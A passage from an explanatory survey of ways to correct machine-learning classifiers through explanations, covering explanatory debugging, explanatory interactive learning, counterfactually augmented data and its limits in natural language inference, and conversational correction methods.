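The first F1 scores are for the classifiers people worked with, which started with ten words. The researchers calculated the second set of scores afterwards, and these reverse the result. Editing explanations was more efficient per action, but people who could edit them labelled far fewer messages, and three labelled none. Explanatory debugging is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce. If people can label quickly, offering them the explanation could leave them with a worse classifier.

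People who could edit explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier works. However, only they had a chart of important words in front of them during the test, so they could read some of the answers from it.

The approach also depends on the type of classifier. Here each bar corresponds to one term in a formula, but a large neural network has no single number to adjust when a user drags a bar.

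### Marking a feature as irrelevant

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduces explanatory interactive learning, which turns a user's corrections into training data and so works with any classifier. The system picks a case, shows its prediction, and uses LIME to show which features mattered. If the prediction is right but rests on the wrong features, the user marks those features as irrelevant. The system then makes several copies of the case with the same label but different values for the marked features, and retrains the classifier with them. Because the marked features vary while the label stays the same, the classifier is less likely to rely on them.

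They tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a patch in one corner whose shade revealed the class in the training data but was random in the test data. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch's shade chosen at random, raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%.

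In this experiment, a program that knew about the patch made all the corrections, so the gain shows what perfect feedback can achieve. The only people in the study were 17 students, who watched a simulated classifier learn but did not correct it. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations eventually showed the correct rule, and fell to 12% when they did not.

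The effect of corrections also depended on the classifier. In another test, two rules fitted the data equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one of them. The corrections clearly moved a linear classifier designed to use few features towards that rule, but had little effect on one without that design.

The correction can also fail when features are correlated. If an officer at the second lender marks only the postcode as irrelevant, the copies will have different postcodes but the same branch as the original. The retrained classifier can then use the branch instead and refuse the same people. The explanation may also be wrong. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites Teso's warning that such methods can rely on fragile and unfaithful explanations.

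### Adding edited examples with the opposite label

The third approach does not require anyone to identify the fault. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 stars. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

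These edits change the correct label. A counterfactual explanation, in contrast, changes the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Suppose "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews. A classifier may learn to treat the word as negative, although a horror film can be good. The worker leaves the word in place when making the review positive, so it now appears once with each label. If s is the value of any unedited feature and the labels are y = 1 and −1, the pair contributes

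$$s \cdot y + s \cdot (-y) = 0$$

to the association between that feature and the label. The edited words keep their association, so the classifier has to rely on them.

Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with classifiers trained on the same number, half of them edited. These are the percentages of correct answers on different test sets:

| Classifier and training data | Ordinary film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
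|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Linear, half edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, half edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The large gains on edited reviews are unsurprising, since the training data contained similar edits. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, because those texts came from other sources. Across five types of classifier, training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons on these texts. It also made the two classifiers in the table slightly worse on ordinary film reviews.

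#### Where the gains fail

The benefit did not carry over to natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa models trained on 8,300 sentence pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, most of them edited, with models trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. The models trained on the edited data did no better on text from other sources, and did worse on a test that added the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which does not change its meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction.

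*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this can happen. The edits cancel the link between the label and every unedited feature, including useful ones. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and workers always create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second. The number of children then appears equally often with both labels, so the classifier may learn to ignore numbers and miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three". Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that if the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the classifier does worse than one trained without the edits.

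They found the same problem in their experiments. RoBERTa trained on edits that only inserted words was right on 79% of new examples of that kind, but on only 55% of examples that changed a negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary examples, it was right on 69% of the negation examples. Training on a wider variety of edits improved results on other datasets.

Later work has therefore tried less restricted edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes and did better than human-written minimal edits in some settings. *CoBA* (2025) reports that its more varied rewrites beat minimal edits in most cases.

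Language models have made edits much easier to produce, but the edits are not always reliable. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, used three language models to write edits in six languages and found mixed effects on accuracy and robustness. They attribute the limited gains to flaws in the edits, which sometimes copied the original text or contradicted themselves. People can also save effort by labeling generated edits instead of writing their own. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), such edits helped a classifier start learning when the real data lacked labels.

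### Corrections in conversation

A user could also explain a correction in ordinary language. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes an image classifier that first identifies concepts people can name, then uses a language model to choose the class from them. Users can correct a concept or type an instruction to the language model. But the language model's weights stay fixed, so an instruction corrects only the current output unless the system includes it again for later images.

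*Talking Back* (2025) proposes a dialogue that would lead to retraining. When a user labels two similar cases differently, the system asks whether the user is sure. The user can reply by naming the difference, and the system learns from the reply. An officer at the invented lender might point out that one applicant has worked in the same trade for ten years. The lender would then need to record this as a new feature, because changing the weights on existing features could not supply the missing information.

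*Talking Back* offers this as a design idea, not a tested system. Other research on dialogue focuses on correcting the user instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), for example, presents a system that tells users when the explanation does not support the conclusion they are drawing. There is still little evidence on whether people can make lasting corrections to a classifier through free conversation, or whether this works better than editing a chart or labelling more examples.
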